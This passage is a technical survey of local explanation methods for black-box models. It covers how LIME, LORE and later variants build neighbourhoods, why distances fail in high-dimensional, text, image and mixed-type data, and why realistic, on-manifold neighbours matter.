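# Latent-space neighbourhoods for explaining models on high-dimensional and mixed-type data

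## How a local explanation is built from nearby inputs

A local explanation is an account of why a trained model gave a particular answer for one input. For example, when a bank's model turns down a loan application, the applicant wants to know which facts about the application mattered. Many such models are black boxes, meaning that the person asking either cannot see their internals or cannot understand them, and so can learn about the model only by submitting inputs and looking at the outputs. Here, b denotes the black box, x the input and b(x) the label it returned.

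A local explanation can show that an accurate model relies on the wrong features. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) examined a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and got 94% of unseen posts right. Explanations of single predictions showed that they depended heavily on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" occurs in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those are in the atheism class. The classifier had learned a quirk of the dataset, which the accuracy figure alone would not have revealed.

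### The common recipe

The usual way to get such an explanation rests on a bet. Over the whole range of possible inputs, the decision boundary of b (the line or surface where its label changes) may be hopelessly tangled, but close to x it is probably simple enough for a simple model to copy. Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018), in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*, describe the procedure as sampling, fitting and extracting. Spelled out a little further, it runs like this:

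1. Generate a set of inputs near x, often a few thousand. This set is the neighbourhood.
2. Submit each neighbour to b and record the answer.
3. Give each neighbour a weight, larger the closer it lies to x.
4. Fit a simple model, the surrogate, to the recorded answers.
5. Read the explanation off the surrogate, for instance from the coefficients of a linear model.

The true labels of the neighbours play no part. The surrogate has to reproduce what b says, including b's mistakes.

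### LIME's objective

Ribeiro and colleagues named their version LIME, for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. It first describes x in terms a person can read: a string x′ of ones and zeros, where each one stands for a word in a text or for a patch of similar pixels in an image. To make a neighbour, LIME switches some of the ones to zero, which deletes those words or greys out those patches. Call the resulting input u and its string u′. LIME then looks for

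ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(b, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

with

L(b, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(u) · (b(u) − g(u′))²

πₓ(u) = exp(−D(x, u)² / σ²)

G is the family of permitted surrogates, here linear models g(u′) = w · u′. b(u) is the probability that b gives to the class in question, so the squared bracket measures how far the surrogate is from b on one neighbour. The factor πₓ(u) gives more weight to errors near x. D is a distance (cosine distance for text, straight-line distance for images), and σ, the kernel width, sets what counts as near: a neighbour at distance σ gets a weight of about 0.37, and one at 2σ gets about 0.02. The last term, Ω(g), limits how many features the surrogate uses. It is zero if g has at most K non-zero weights and infinite otherwise. Minimising the whole expression exactly is intractable, so Ribeiro and colleagues first pick K features with the Lasso, a form of regression that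 drives most weights to zero, and then use least squares to compute the weights of those K features, which form the explanation.

Laugel and colleagues point out that, for tabular data, LIME draws neighbours from a normal distribution with the mean and spread of the whole dataset, regardless of where x lies. Only the weights πₓ make the explanation local. Many of the sampled points have weights close to zero, as *Green LIME* (2025) notes, so they take computing time but contribute little to the explanation.

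### One prediction, two explanations

A small example shows how much a local explanation depends on which inputs count as "near". Suppose b takes two numerical features, x₁ and x₂, and returns 1 when x₂ is greater than x₁² and 0 otherwise, so its boundary is a parabola. The input to explain is x = (1, 1.25), which b labels 1. We compare two neighbourhoods, each containing x and four neighbours made by moving one feature at a time up or down. The moves are 0.5 in the first neighbourhood and 2.5 in the second.

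| Point | Step of 0.5 | Label | Step of 2.5 | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x itself | (1, 1.25) | 1 | (1, 1.25) | 1 |
| x₁ up | (1.5, 1.25) | 0 | (3.5, 1.25) | 0 |
| x₁ down | (0.5, 1.25) | 1 | (−1.5, 1.25) | 0 |
| x₂ up | (1, 1.75) | 1 | (1, 3.75) | 1 |
| x₂ down | (1, 0.75) | 0 | (1, −1.25) | 0 |

Ordinary least squares gives g = 0.35 − 1.0·x₁ + 1.0·x₂ on the narrow set and g = 0.15 + 0·x₁ + 0.2·x₂ on the wide set. In the first surrogate, both features matter equally and raising x₁ lowers the output. In the second, x₁ is irrelevant. Both calculations are correct, but over the wide span, moving either left or right crosses the parabola, and the two effects cancel.

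Pooling all nine points and weighting them with LIME's kernel gives the same result. With σ = 0.75 the coefficients are −1.00 and +1.00; with σ = 5 they are −0.05 and +0.24. The narrower kernel gives a better fit here, but it is still crude. Near x, the true boundary rises by about 2.2 units of x₂ for each unit of x₁, so even the narrow fit understates the effect of x₁.

Laugel and colleagues trained a random forest on two interlocking crescents of points and used LIME to explain three predictions in different places. The three fitted lines had similar slopes even though the boundary ran in a different direction near each point, so they followed its overall shape rather than its local one. A narrower kernel helped only slightly. On a credit dataset, the surrogate's average agreement with the forest close to x was 0.67 with LIME's default width and 0.70 with a tuned width. It rose to 0.85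 when they sampled around the nearest stretch of boundary instead of reweighting a sample drawn from the whole input space. This suggests that where the neighbours are placed can matter more than how they are weighted.

One cannot simply shrink σ either. *s-LIME* (2022) reports that a width of 0.1 made every coefficient zero for one instance of a wine dataset. Explanations are more sensitive to the width for inputs close to a boundary. In a two-feature test in *Locally Invariant Explanations* (2022), the attributions for a point deep inside a class hardly changed between two widths, while those for points near the edge changed considerably. *Conditional Local Importance by Quantile Expectations* (2024) notes that there is still no widely accepted rule for choosing the width when the structure of b is unknown.

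### LORE: bred neighbours and rules

Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues (2018), in *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems*, changed both the source of the neighbours and the form of the explanation. Their method, LORE, works on table records with two possible labels. It starts from many copies of x and breeds them for ten generations with a genetic algorithm. In each generation some pairs of records swap the values of two features (crossover), some records receive random new values drawn from the observed distribution of a feature (mutation), and the fittest survive. The fitness of a candidate u is

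fitness(u) = I[b(u) = b(x)] + (1 − d(x, u)) − I[u = x]

where I[…] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if not, and d is a distance between 0 and 1. The first term rewards candidates that get the same label as x, the middle term rewards closeness, and the last penalises a mere copy of x. LORE then repeats the run with b(u) ≠ b(x) in the first term and merges the two populations. Half of the search therefore aims at records with the same label as x and half at records with the other label, and the neighbours crowd around the boundary. Closeness already enters through the fitness function, which does the job that πₓ does in LIME.

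The surrogate is a decision tree, and Guidotti and colleagues show how to read it with a loan example. The applicant is 22, works as a clerk and has an income of 800, and b outputs "deny". The applicant's path down the tree gives the factual rule: if age is at most 25, job is clerk and income is at most 900, then deny. Four other paths end in "grant". Two of them require a single change, either an income above 900 or a different job, and the other two require two changes. LORE returns the paths that require the fewest changes as counterfactual rules.

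A counterfactual is an input close to x that b labels differently. Here it would be the same young clerk with an income just over 900. The tree only predicts that b would grant this loan, and checking that prediction requires running b on the altered record. Guidotti and colleagues report how often the tree and b agree on such records as a separate score.

This line of work began with LIME and LORE, and later methods have changed every step of the procedure. In *Which LIME should I trust?*, Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) counted more than 21,000 papers citing LIME by January 2025 and sorted its many variants by the step they change.

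### Fidelity, stability and faithfulness

Fidelity is the degree to which the surrogate agrees with b on the neighbourhood. For labels it can be the share of neighbours on which the two agree. For numerical outputs, Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, use the coefficient of determination,

R² = 1 − Σ(b(u) − g(u))² / Σ(b(u) − b̄)²

where b̄ is the average of b's outputs. A perfect copy scores 1, and a surrogate no better than a constant scores 0 or less. In the parabola example the narrow surrogate, with a cut-off at 0.5, gets all five labels right and has an R² of 0.83. The wide one gets four right, has an R² of 0.42, and the label it misses is that of x itself.

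A fidelity score is measured on a particular set of neighbours, which makes scores hard to compare. On a German credit dataset, LORE's trees scored 0.988, while a single tree fitted to all the test records at once scored 0.571. But each tree was scored on the data it was fitted to, which meant generated neighbours for LORE's trees and real records for the single tree. The gap was much smaller, 0.925 against 0.880, on the simpler test of whether the tree and b agree about x.

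Stability measures how similar the explanations of the same x are across repeated runs. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos run the method several times with fresh random neighbours and average the cosine similarity over all pairs of coefficient vectors. A result of 1 means that all the vectors point the same way, but it doesn't show that the explanation is correct, since a method that returned the same wrong answer every time would also score 1.

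Faithfulness is the hardest of the three to define. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define it as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and they distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. High fidelity is evidence of faithfulness only if we assume that two models with the same outputs reason in the same way. This assumption can easily fail. If income and postcode vary together in every neighbour, a surrogate that uses only postcode can match b's outputs perfectly even though b uses only income. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation is completely faithful, and call for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, which might vary across regions of the input space.

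### Codes in place of raw features

LIME and LORE both make neighbours by editing the features of x directly. This is harmless with two numerical columns, but when the inputs are words, columns that depend on one another, or thousands of pixels, raw distances are a poor guide to similarity and the edits can produce inputs that never occur. The alternative is to produce the neighbours with a second model, the generator.

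The simplest generator is an autoencoder, a pair of neural networks trained together. The encoder E turns an input x into a short list of numbers, the code z = E(x), and the decoder D turns a code back into an input. The space of possible codes is the latent space. Training a plain autoencoder minimises the average reconstruction error, usually the squared distance between x and D(E(x)) (Bank, Koenigstein and Giryes, 2020, *Autoencoders*). The code is normally much shorter than the input, since otherwise the networks could pass x through unchanged. This objective does not constrain what D produces from a code that lies between the codes of the training data.

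*Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) introduced the variational autoencoder, which adds a constraint on the codes. For each input, the encoder returns a distribution over possible codes, described by a mean and a spread, and the decoder reconstructs the input from a code drawn at random from that distribution. A second term in the loss, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalises distributions that differ from a fixed one, the prior, which is usually a standard normal distribution. After training, the decoder should be able to turn a code drawn from the prior into a plausible input.

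Makhzani, Goodfellow and colleagues (2015), in *Adversarial Autoencoders*, instead enforce the prior with a third network, the discriminator, which learns to distinguish the encoder's codes from random draws from the prior. The encoder is trained to make its codes, taken together, indistinguishable from those draws. When they encoded images of handwritten digits as two numbers each, their variational autoencoder left patches of the latent space to which no image mapped, while their adversarial autoencoder filled the space.

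A denoising autoencoder receives a damaged input, such as a sentence with words missing, and has to return the original. In *Educating Text Autoencoders*, Shen, Mueller and colleagues (2019) combined this with an adversarial autoencoder and proved, under simplifying assumptions, that the denoising objective favours nearby codes for similar inputs, whereas the adversarial objective alone does not.

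With any of these, we can generate neighbours by encoding x as z, decoding codes close to z, and submitting the decoded inputs to b. Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2020) applied LORE in the latent space of an adversarial autoencoder in *Black Box Explanation by Learning Image Exemplars in the Latent Feature Space*. This replaces one set of assumptions with another. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that no feature-attribution method is free of assumptions. One that users rarely see is the choice of which neighbourhood counts as local. Neighbours made by editing x are easy to read but may be unlike any input b will receive. Decoded neighbours may look real, but they depend on how the generator arranges its codes and what it loses in reconstruction, neither of which is determined by b. This leaves open where the neighbours should come from if the explanation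 is to be readable and still be about b.

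## What "near" means for pixels, words and mixed records

LIME and LORE both rely on a numerical distance between x and each neighbour. With hundreds of columns, these distances become nearly equal. With images and text, they don't reflect meaning. With mixed-type records (table rows that hold both numbers and categories), they depend on an arbitrary choice of how to weigh numerical differences against categorical ones. This section does not cover whether the neighbours could occur in reality.

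### Concentration of distances

If two random points have d independent coordinates, each uniform between 0 and 1, the squared difference in one coordinate averages 1/6, with a variance of 7/180. The squared distance is the sum over all coordinates, about d/6, so the distance is about √(d/6). Its standard deviation stays near 0.24 however large d becomes, which is about 19% of the distance at d = 10 and about 2% at d = 784, the number of pixels in a 28-by-28 image of a handwritten digit. In 784 dimensions, practically every pair of random points is between 10.4 and 12.4 apart.

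Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues (1999), in *When Is "Nearest Neighbor" Meaningful?*, proved a general version. Divide the variance of the distance by the square of its mean. If this ratio goes to zero as d grows, then for any ε > 0 the probability that

farthest distance ≤ (1 + ε) · nearest distance

goes to 1. The proof is short. Under that condition, each distance divided by its mean converges to 1. The largest and the smallest of a fixed number of such ratios then also converge to 1, and so does the quotient of the two.

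The theorem does not require independent columns. In one simulation every column was correlated with every other, and the contrast between near and far points fell almost exactly as it did for independent uniform columns. With a million uniform points, the farthest was about ten million times as far away as the nearest in one dimension, but only four times as far in 20 dimensions.

The table shows the weights that LIME's kernel gives to the uniform points above, with the width σ fixed at 1 and with LIME's default for tabular data, 0.75√d. Each range runs from the weight of a point whose squared distance is one standard deviation above average to the weight of a point one standard deviation below.

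| Columns d | Typical distance | Spread as share of distance | Weight, σ = 1 | Weight, σ = 0.75√d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.29 | 19% | 0.10 to 0.35 | 0.67 to 0.83 |
| 100 | 4.08 | 6% | 8 × 10⁻⁹ to 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.72 to 0.77 |
| 784 | 11.43 | 2% | 7 × 10⁻⁶⁰ to 4 × 10⁻⁵⁵ | 0.73 to 0.75 |

Multiplying all the weights by the same constant leaves a weighted least-squares fit unchanged, so only the ratios between weights matter. At the default width and 784 columns, these ratios are close to 1, so the kernel has almost no effect and the surrogate is in effect fitted to the whole sample. At σ = 1, a few slightly closer points determine the fit, because a point at the near end of the range outweighs one at the far end by about 60,000 to 1, although their distances differ by only 4%.

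Intermediate widths reduce one fault but worsen the other. No width can make up for a sample with no near points, and even the closest of 5,000 random points would be roughly 10.5 away.

If the columns are normally distributed and standardised to a standard deviation of 1, the typical weight at the default width drops from 0.74 to about 0.03, but at 784 columns most weights still lie between 0.02 and 0.04. Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025) point out in *Beyond Linear Surrogates* that the default width exceeds 1 once there are two or more columns, which they consider too wide to count as local.

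### How far low intrinsic dimension helps

Real data, however, do not look like uniform noise. Neighbouring pixels vary together, and so do income and rent. *On the Difficulty of Nearest Neighbor Search* (2012) notes that distances concentrate more slowly when the dimensions depend on one another. Many datasets with hundreds of columns have a low intrinsic dimension, varying in only a few independent directions. *Breaking the curse of dimensionality with Isolation Kernel* (2021) suggests that this may be why classifiers based on nearest neighbours still work on such data.

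Beyer and colleagues had already built such a case by placing their points on a two-dimensional plane inside a space of up to 100 dimensions. The contrast stayed about the same as with one or two columns. Clusters also help preserve contrast. According to *The Exploitation of Distance Distributions for Clustering* (2021), the concentration argument does not apply as long as the distribution of distances has several peaks, as it can when x belongs to a tight group and everything else is far away.

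It is less clear how much of this carries over to a given dataset. Beyer and colleagues also tested colour histograms of about 13,500 images, reduced to 64 dimensions. For 15% of the queries, at least half of the images lay within three times the distance to the nearest one. The nearest image therefore stood out more than it would with 20 uniform columns, but much less than intuition from two or three dimensions suggests.

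Low intrinsic dimension helps when searching a dataset for real records similar to x, but it does little for explanation methods that generate neighbours by disturbing each column separately. If independent normal noise with standard deviation s is added to every pixel of a digit, the result lies about s√d from the original, with a spread of about 0.7s. At 784 pixels the spread is 2.5% of the distance, however few directions real digits vary in, because the noise goes in all 784. To benefit from the low intrinsic dimension, a method would first have to learn the few directions in which the data vary, then generate neighbours along them.

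This is a good argument for latent codes, provided the codes are short. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) describes the same loss of contrast in learned embeddings, the long vectors that search systems use to represent text, and treats it as a key reason similarity search gets worse as the vectors get longer.

A second objection is that concentration need not make neighbours meaningless at all. Vandaele, Kang and colleagues (2021), in *The Curse Revisited*, split each observed point into a true position and random noise. Suppose that y is truly closer to x than z is. They ask how likely it is that y still looks closer once noise has been added to all three. The answer depends on the gap between the two squared true distances:

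gap = ‖x − z‖² − ‖x − y‖²

The probability of the correct order tends to 1 if the gap grows faster than √d, and to one half, which is chance, if it grows more slowly. The size of the noise does not affect either limit. Neighbours can therefore be in the right order even when noise makes up most of every distance and all the distances look alike.

This is reassuring for methods that only rank points, such as taking the ten nearest records, but less so for LIME, whose weights depend on the distances themselves.

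### Distance against meaning

Even distances with plenty of contrast can put the wrong things close together. Suppose a handwritten 1 is a vertical stroke, one pixel wide and 20 pixels tall, in white (value 1) on black (value 0). Shifting it one pixel to the right turns 20 pixels off and 20 others on, so the squared distance is 40 and the distance is 6.3. Adding a six-pixel bar at the top of the original stroke makes it look like a 7, but changes only six pixels, so the distance is 2.4. The 7 is therefore much closer to the original 1 in pixel distance than the shifted 1 is, even though the shift is barely visible.

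Word counts have a similar defect. A vector can represent a review of ten different words with a one for each word it contains. Replacing "good" with either "bad" or "great" leaves nine words in common, so both new reviews are at cosine distance 0.1 from the original. A faithful paraphrase that shares no word with the original is at distance 1, the maximum. A neighbourhood built on this distance would include the review with the opposite meaning and leave out the paraphrase.

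### Switching segments and words

LIME's answer for images and text is to stop measuring pixels or words and count switches. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, set out the image version in detail. An algorithm called quickshift groups the pixels into segments by colour and position, often around 100 of them. For each new image, and for each segment, a coin flip decides whether to keep the segment or paint it over with its own average colour. The distance from the original is the cosine distance between the string of switches and a string of all ones. Every segment counts the same, so the weight depends only on how many of the d segments are off. With s segments off it is

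weight = exp( −(1 − √(1 − s/d))² / (2ν²) )

where ν is the kernel width, 0.25 by default. The formula gives about 0.98 with a tenth of the segments off, 0.50 with half off and 0.02 with nine-tenths off.

A shifted digit is no longer a problem, because the method never shifts anything. But concentration returns, because each segment is switched on or off by a coin flip. With 100 segments, the number switched off is 50, give or take 5, and most weights fall between 0.42 and 0.59. The chance of an image having ten or fewer segments off is about 10⁻¹⁷, so a sample of 1,000 will not contain a nearly intact image.

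The text version of LIME avoids this. It first picks how many words to delete, with every number from 1 to d equally likely, and then picks which ones (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020, *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*). Lightly edited texts therefore turn up as often as heavily edited ones. Here d is the number of distinct words in the text, and deleting a word removes every occurrence of it, so if "good" appears ten times, the text loses all ten or none.

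#### What the coefficients measure

Garreau and Mardaoui worked out what LIME's image coefficients converge to as the number of generated images grows. The general formula is unwieldy, but it becomes simple when the kernel is very wide. The coefficient of segment j is then

βⱼ = 2 · ( E[b(u) | segment j on] − E[b(u)] )

where E is the average over all random on-off patterns. Since segment j is on half of the time, this equals the average output with j on minus the average output with j off. It is a sensible measure of how much the segment matters. But it averages over images that have lost about half of their segments, and what b does with such images may have little to do with what it does near x.

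Their shape detector example shows the consequence. Let b return 1 if all the pixels of some shape are lit and 0 otherwise, and suppose the shape spans p segments. Then b returns 1 only if all p segments are on, which has probability 1/2ᵖ overall and 1/2ᵖ⁻¹ given that segment j is on. Putting these into the formula gives each of the p segments a coefficient of 1/2ᵖ⁻¹.

If the shape fits within one segment, the coefficient is 1. If, for the same model and image, quickshift cuts the shape into four, each piece gets a coefficient of 0.125, although removing any one of them from x would still take the output from 1 to 0. Garreau and Mardaoui ran LIME five times on a digit, with 1,000 images per run, and the coefficients were close to these predictions.

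By the same formula, a segment that already has nearly the same colour throughout gets a coefficient near zero, even if b relies on it heavily, because painting it with its average colour changes almost nothing. The explanation is also linear in b, so the explanation of a random forest is the average of the explanations of its trees. For models that vary smoothly with their inputs, Garreau and Mardaoui also found that LIME's coefficients are close to integrated gradients summed over each segment. Integrated gradients is a method that adds up the model's gradients along a path from a blank input to x.

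None of this settles the kernel width. Mardaoui and Garreau show a review in which the coefficient of "came" is negative at ν ≈ 0.1 and positive above 0.2. Their guarantee that the coefficients converge is also weak in practice. For images, the number of samples it requires grows with d⁷ · exp(4/ν²), and at the default width the second factor alone is about 6 × 10²⁷. The evidence that 1,000 samples are enough comes from experiments, not the theorem.

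#### What switching cannot reach

Each distinct word in a text is either kept or deleted, so a text of n words has at most 2ⁿ variants, counting the original and the empty text. "The food was not good" has 32 variants, none of which contains "bad" or "great", so the neighbourhood holds no information about how either word would affect b's output. The variants "the food was good" and "food was not good" count as equally close to the original, although only the first reverses its meaning.

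When a text is short, LIME may have to repeat neighbours. Twelve distinct words allow only 4,096 variants, but LIME draws 5,000 samples by default.

Images do not have this problem. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) used LIME's defaults of 50 segments and 1,000 samples, so it tried about one in a trillion of the 2⁵⁰ possible images. With images, the problem is the segments themselves. According to *LIMEcraft* (2021), automatic segmentation goes wrong when one object partly covers another, when the image is noisy, and on patterns such as a zebra's stripes, because the algorithm uses colour and not what the image shows. *LIMEcraft* lets users draw the segments by hand. This may well produce better units, but the explanation then depends on where a person thinks the meaningful parts are.

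### Mixed-type records

For tables, the problem is deciding how large a difference in income should count as much as a change of job. Suppose a bank's records have ages from 20 to 70 with a standard deviation of 12, and incomes from 500 to 4,500 with a standard deviation of 500. Clerks make up 30% of the applicants and drivers 5%. Applicant A is a 22-year-old clerk with an income of 800, and applicant B is a 32-year-old driver with an income of 1,800.

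Gower's distance, a standard choice for such data, is an average over the columns. *Statistical Jump Model for Mixed-Type Data with Missing Data Imputation* (2024) writes it as

distance = Σ wₚ δₚ / Σ wₚ

For a numerical column p, δₚ is the absolute difference divided by the column's range. For a categorical column it is 0 if the categories match and 1 if they differ. The weights wₚ are usually all 1. For A and B this gives (0.20 + 0.25 + 1) / 3 = 0.48.

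The main alternative is one-hot coding, which gives every category its own column of zeros and ones and then uses straight-line distance. A change from clerk to driver turns one column off and another on, which adds 2 to the squared distance. A numerical column scaled to run from 0 to 1 can add at most 1, and only when one record has the lowest value in the data and the other has the highest. Standardising the numerical columns removes this cap, so a numerical difference can outweigh a change of category. Standardising the one-hot columns as well makes a switch to or from a rare category add a large amount to the distance, because a column with few ones is divided by a small standard deviation.

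| Measure | Age | Income | Job | Job's share of the total | Income gap equal to this change of job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gower (before averaging) | 0.20 | 0.25 | 1 | 69% | 4,000 |
| One-hot, numbers scaled 0–1 (squared) | 0.04 | 0.06 | 2 | 95% | 5,657 |
| One-hot, numbers standardised (squared) | 0.69 | 4.00 | 2 | 30% | 707 |
| All columns standardised (squared) | 0.69 | 4.00 | 25.8 | 85% | 2,540 |

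The last column gives the exchange rate, which is the income gap that counts as much as a change of occupation. It varies eightfold between common ways of preparing the same table. One preparation gives 5,657, which is larger than any income gap in the data, so a clerk earning 800 is closer to a clerk earning 4,500 than to a driver earning 800.

*Unbiased mixed variables distance* (2024) discusses a known bias of Gower's distance towards categorical columns. Such a bias could arise because two random records often differ more in a categorical column than in a numerical one. Two random values from a numerical column spread evenly between 0 and 1 differ by 1/3 on average. Two random records differ in a category with two equally common values half of the time, and in one with ten equally common values 90% of the time. Gower's distance therefore gives these categories 1.5 and 2.7 times the average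 influence of the numerical column. The paper constructs distances without this kind of bias and recommends them as a more objective starting point for exploring data.

That is a reasonable aim when exploring data, but an explanation needs to weight the columns as b does. Dividing each column's contribution by its average would make all the columns count equally, but this still assumes that a typical difference in job matters as much as a typical difference in income. If b doesn't use job at all, it treats two applicants who differ only in job as identical. The explanation is supposed to find out how b weights the columns, and no neutral weighting is available beforehand.

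Both Gower's distance and one-hot coding treat all categories as equally different, so a clerk is as far from a cashier as from a surgeon. LIME's own tabular version removes the mismatch between numerical and categorical columns by cutting the numerical ones into bins, which turns numbers into categories. Two incomes one unit apart then count as different if a bin's edge falls between them, while two at opposite ends of the same bin count as the same.

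Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, tested LIME and two other methods on 32 datasets in which, on average, 37% of the columns were categorical. They normalised the numbers and one-hot encoded the categories, which is common practice. The quality of the explanations seemed to depend mainly on the complexity of the dataset and the distribution of its features, rather than on how well the model predicted. They did not vary the distance, so we cannot tell from their results how much of this is due to the encoding.

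### Repairs that stay in the raw space

#### HF-LIME: sampling inside a ball

Shrestha and colleagues deal with the kernel width in HF-LIME, which draws neighbours directly from a ball around x instead of sampling widely and then reweighting. It picks a random direction and then a radius from a distribution that already includes the kernel. It also replaces LIME's linear surrogate with a sum of hinge functions, which are flat up to some value of a feature and sloped beyond it, so the surrogate can bend.

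HF-LIME was compared with LIME and with LEMON, an earlier method that uses the same ball but keeps a linear surrogate. The test covered five tables with 9 to 32 columns, three kinds of black box and six kernel widths. Each explanation was scored by its surrogate's root mean squared error against b on 50,000 fresh points from the ball. HF-LIME's error was on average 64.8% lower than LIME's and 32% lower than LEMON's. LEMON's was 47% lower than LIME's, so most of the improvement came from where the points were sampled and less from the more flexible surrogate. LEMON sometimes did better than HF-LIME, as with a neural network on the breast cancer table at LIME's default width, where LEMON's error was 0.228 and HF-LIME's was 0.287.

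Distances still concentrate when samples are drawn from a ball. In n dimensions, most points drawn with a Gaussian kernel of width σ lie about σ√n from x. The user gains control over that radius, but this helps little if the width is badly chosen. At the default width the typical radius is 0.75n, or 24 for the 32 columns of the breast cancer table. If the columns are standardised, typical records lie less than 6 from the average one. With a naive Bayes classifier on this table, both LEMON and HF-LIME had an error of only 0.001 at the default width, plausibly because b gives almost the same answer everywhere so far out. If so, nearly any surrogate would do well, and the low error reveals little about b near x.

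#### ABLE: walking to the boundary

Khadka, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *ABLE*, also address the question of where to put the points, but they measure closeness to the decision boundary instead of closeness to x. Their method has three steps:

1. Make 150 noisy copies of x within a radius of 0.2.
2. Push each copy across the boundary with an adversarial attack, a search for the smallest change that flips b's label. Then push the result back with a second attack. This leaves a pair of points on either side of the boundary.
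3. Fit a logistic regression to the pairs.

Khadka and colleagues tested this on 18 models, using three neural network designs on each of six tables. The average R² was 0.906 with their best attack and 0.502 with LIME, and some version of ABLE scored highest on 16 of the 18 models. ABLE's top features also changed slightly less than LIME's after a small change to x. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between the top features before and after the change was 0.90 to 0.93 for the versions of ABLE and 0.88 for LIME.

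Part of the gap in fidelity comes from scoring each method on its own neighbourhood, since it is easier to be accurate within a ball of radius 0.2 than across LIME's wide sample. The gap also narrows without the gradients of b, which the best attack uses but a black box does not provide. The version that works without gradients scored 0.831, which is still well above LIME.

ABLE does not solve the problem of mixed types. Khadka and colleagues encode categories as numbers, for example by assigning each one an integer, and then standardise the columns. A column with two categories has a standard deviation of at most 0.5 before standardising, so afterwards the two values are at least 2 apart, ten times the radius of 0.2. With ten equally common categories, the gap between adjacent codes is about 0.35, still larger than the radius. The noisy copies of x therefore have codes such as 1.1, which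 match no category. Two of the six tables, on mushrooms and cars, have only categorical columns, so their R² measures agreement on points that are not valid records. Integer codes also place some categories closer together than others, regardless of their meaning. Khadka and colleagues leave images to future work and suggest using distances designed to match human perception.

#### Similarity by what the features do

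Another repair is to define similarity by the features' effects instead of their values. *EXPLAN*, by Rasouli and Yu, partly does this for tables. It draws random records and trains a random forest to imitate b, then uses the forest to estimate how much each feature contributes to each prediction. Where a random record differs from x in some feature but the two values contribute about equally, *EXPLAN* replaces the record's value with that of x. For example, if x is a clerk and being a driver has the same effect, it changes a driver's job to clerk, and the difference in job no longer counts. How much a difference in one feature counts relative to another then depends on the imitation of b instead of the scaling of the columns, though it is only as good as the imitation.

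*Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2026) uses a fixed set of existing records instead of generated neighbours. For each record and feature, its method, R-LOCO, computes how much worse a model's prediction becomes without that feature. Each record then has a list of importance scores, all in the same unit whether the feature is a number or a category. R-LOCO groups records with similar lists and explains each record by its group's average list.

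R-LOCO was tested on artificial models whose locally important features are known. In the simplest, six features are uniform between −1 and 1, and the output is x₁ + x₂ if x₆ is at most 0 and x₃ + x₄ otherwise. So only two of the first four features affect the output locally for any one record. R-LOCO identified 97% of the locally important features and LIME 53%. Grouping records by raw values instead of importance scores gave 89%.

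The comparison with raw grouping isolates the effect of the new distance, which depends on the model. On a second model, with squares and square roots, grouping with the new distance found 86%, compared with 74% for raw grouping. On a third, in which features multiply one another, the advantage nearly disappeared, with 67% for the new distance, 65% for raw grouping and 44% for LIME.

Amoukou and Brunel also give a case in which the method fails. If the output is x₂ when x₁ is positive and −x₂ when x₁ is negative, leaving out either feature increases the error by the same amount in both regions. Both regions therefore have the same importance scores, and R-LOCO cannot separate them even though x₂ has opposite effects in the two. Adding the sign of the error to the scores fixes this particular example.

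Of the three difficulties, R-LOCO makes the most progress on the exchange rate between features, at least in principle. The artificial models had only numerical features, so they did not test it on mixed records. Most users would want to explain a new case, such as a loan applicant, which has no importance scores yet. R-LOCO assigns the applicant to the group whose members are closest in the original columns, by straight-line distance or by the sum of absolute differences, so someone still has to decide what difference in income should count as much as a change of job.

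## Realistic and unrealistic neighbours

A neighbour can be close to x by any of these measures and still be an input that never occurs. Real data usually occupy only a thin region of the input space, called the data manifold, and inputs far from it are off-manifold. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, attribute the shape of this region to hidden causes. If k hidden causes determine n features almost exactly, a record can vary in only k directions. Its features must then satisfy n − k equations, and an off-manifold input breaks at least one of them. Noisy data have no sharp boundary, so Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, define the manifold more loosely, as the inputs where the probability density of the data exceeds a threshold that the user must choose.

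The usual ways of making neighbours can produce points off the data manifold in images, text and tables. LIME for images may cover a dog's muzzle with a flat grey patch, which would not appear in a real photograph. LIME for text may delete words and turn "the food was not good" into "the was good". In a table, drawing each column separately may produce a 19-year-old with 30 years' employment, which is impossible even though each value is common on its own.

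### The argument for realistic neighbours

The argument for staying on the manifold has three premises:

1. An explanation should describe what b does with inputs that occur.
2. Changing features independently of one another produces inputs that do not occur.
3. The answers b gives to such inputs are extrapolation, because nothing in its training determined them.

The second premise is the easiest to check, and whether it holds depends on the data. It is false if the columns are independent, because any combination of real values is then realistic, but it is often true if they are strongly dependent. Suppose ages range evenly from 18 to 68, and years of employment range evenly from zero to the number of years since the person turned 18. If a method draws the two columns separately, a quarter of its records will describe people who started work before they were 18. Small changes are less likely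 to produce unrealistic records. For example, adding a year to the age of a 45-year-old with ten years' employment gives an ordinary record.

The third premise is plausible for flexible models, which can behave differently on unrealistic probes than on real inputs. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (Yeh, Lee and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical classifier that tends to answer "dog" whenever an image contains many random black pixels. Explanations that black out pixels would partly describe this quirk. Frye and colleagues found something similar with a network that recognises handwritten digits. When they kept some pixels of a digit and took the rest from other digits, single pixels had a noticeable effect mainly when most of the original digit remained. When they filled in the missing pixels realistically, single pixels had a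 noticeable effect with far fewer of the original pixels in place.

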